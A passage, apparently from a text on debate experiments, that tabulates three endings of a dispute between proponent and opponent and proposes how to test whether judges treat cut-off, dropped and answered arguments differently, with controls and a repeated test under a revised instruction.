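| The debate stops after O2 | cut off | rejected |
| The proponent has another turn but only repeats an earlier point | dropped | rejected |
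| The proponent replies that the log came from an older build | answered | accepted |

The last two endings have the same number of turns and the same final speaker. If their final turns were also equally long, a difference between the verdicts would show how much the content of the reply mattered. Comparing the first two endings would show whether judges treat a dropped argument differently from a cut-off one, though the extra turn could also affect their verdicts. Adding an irrelevant turn, written by neither debater, to the first ending would help control for that.

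The experimenters could then repeat the test with an instruction to penalise silence only when a side had a turn to reply. If the judges understood the instruction, it should make them harsher on the proponent in the second ending but not in the first. The test would need many disputes, with the proponent right in some and the opponent right in others. Otherwise, as with the four detective stories, the results might depend on which disputes the experimenters chose.
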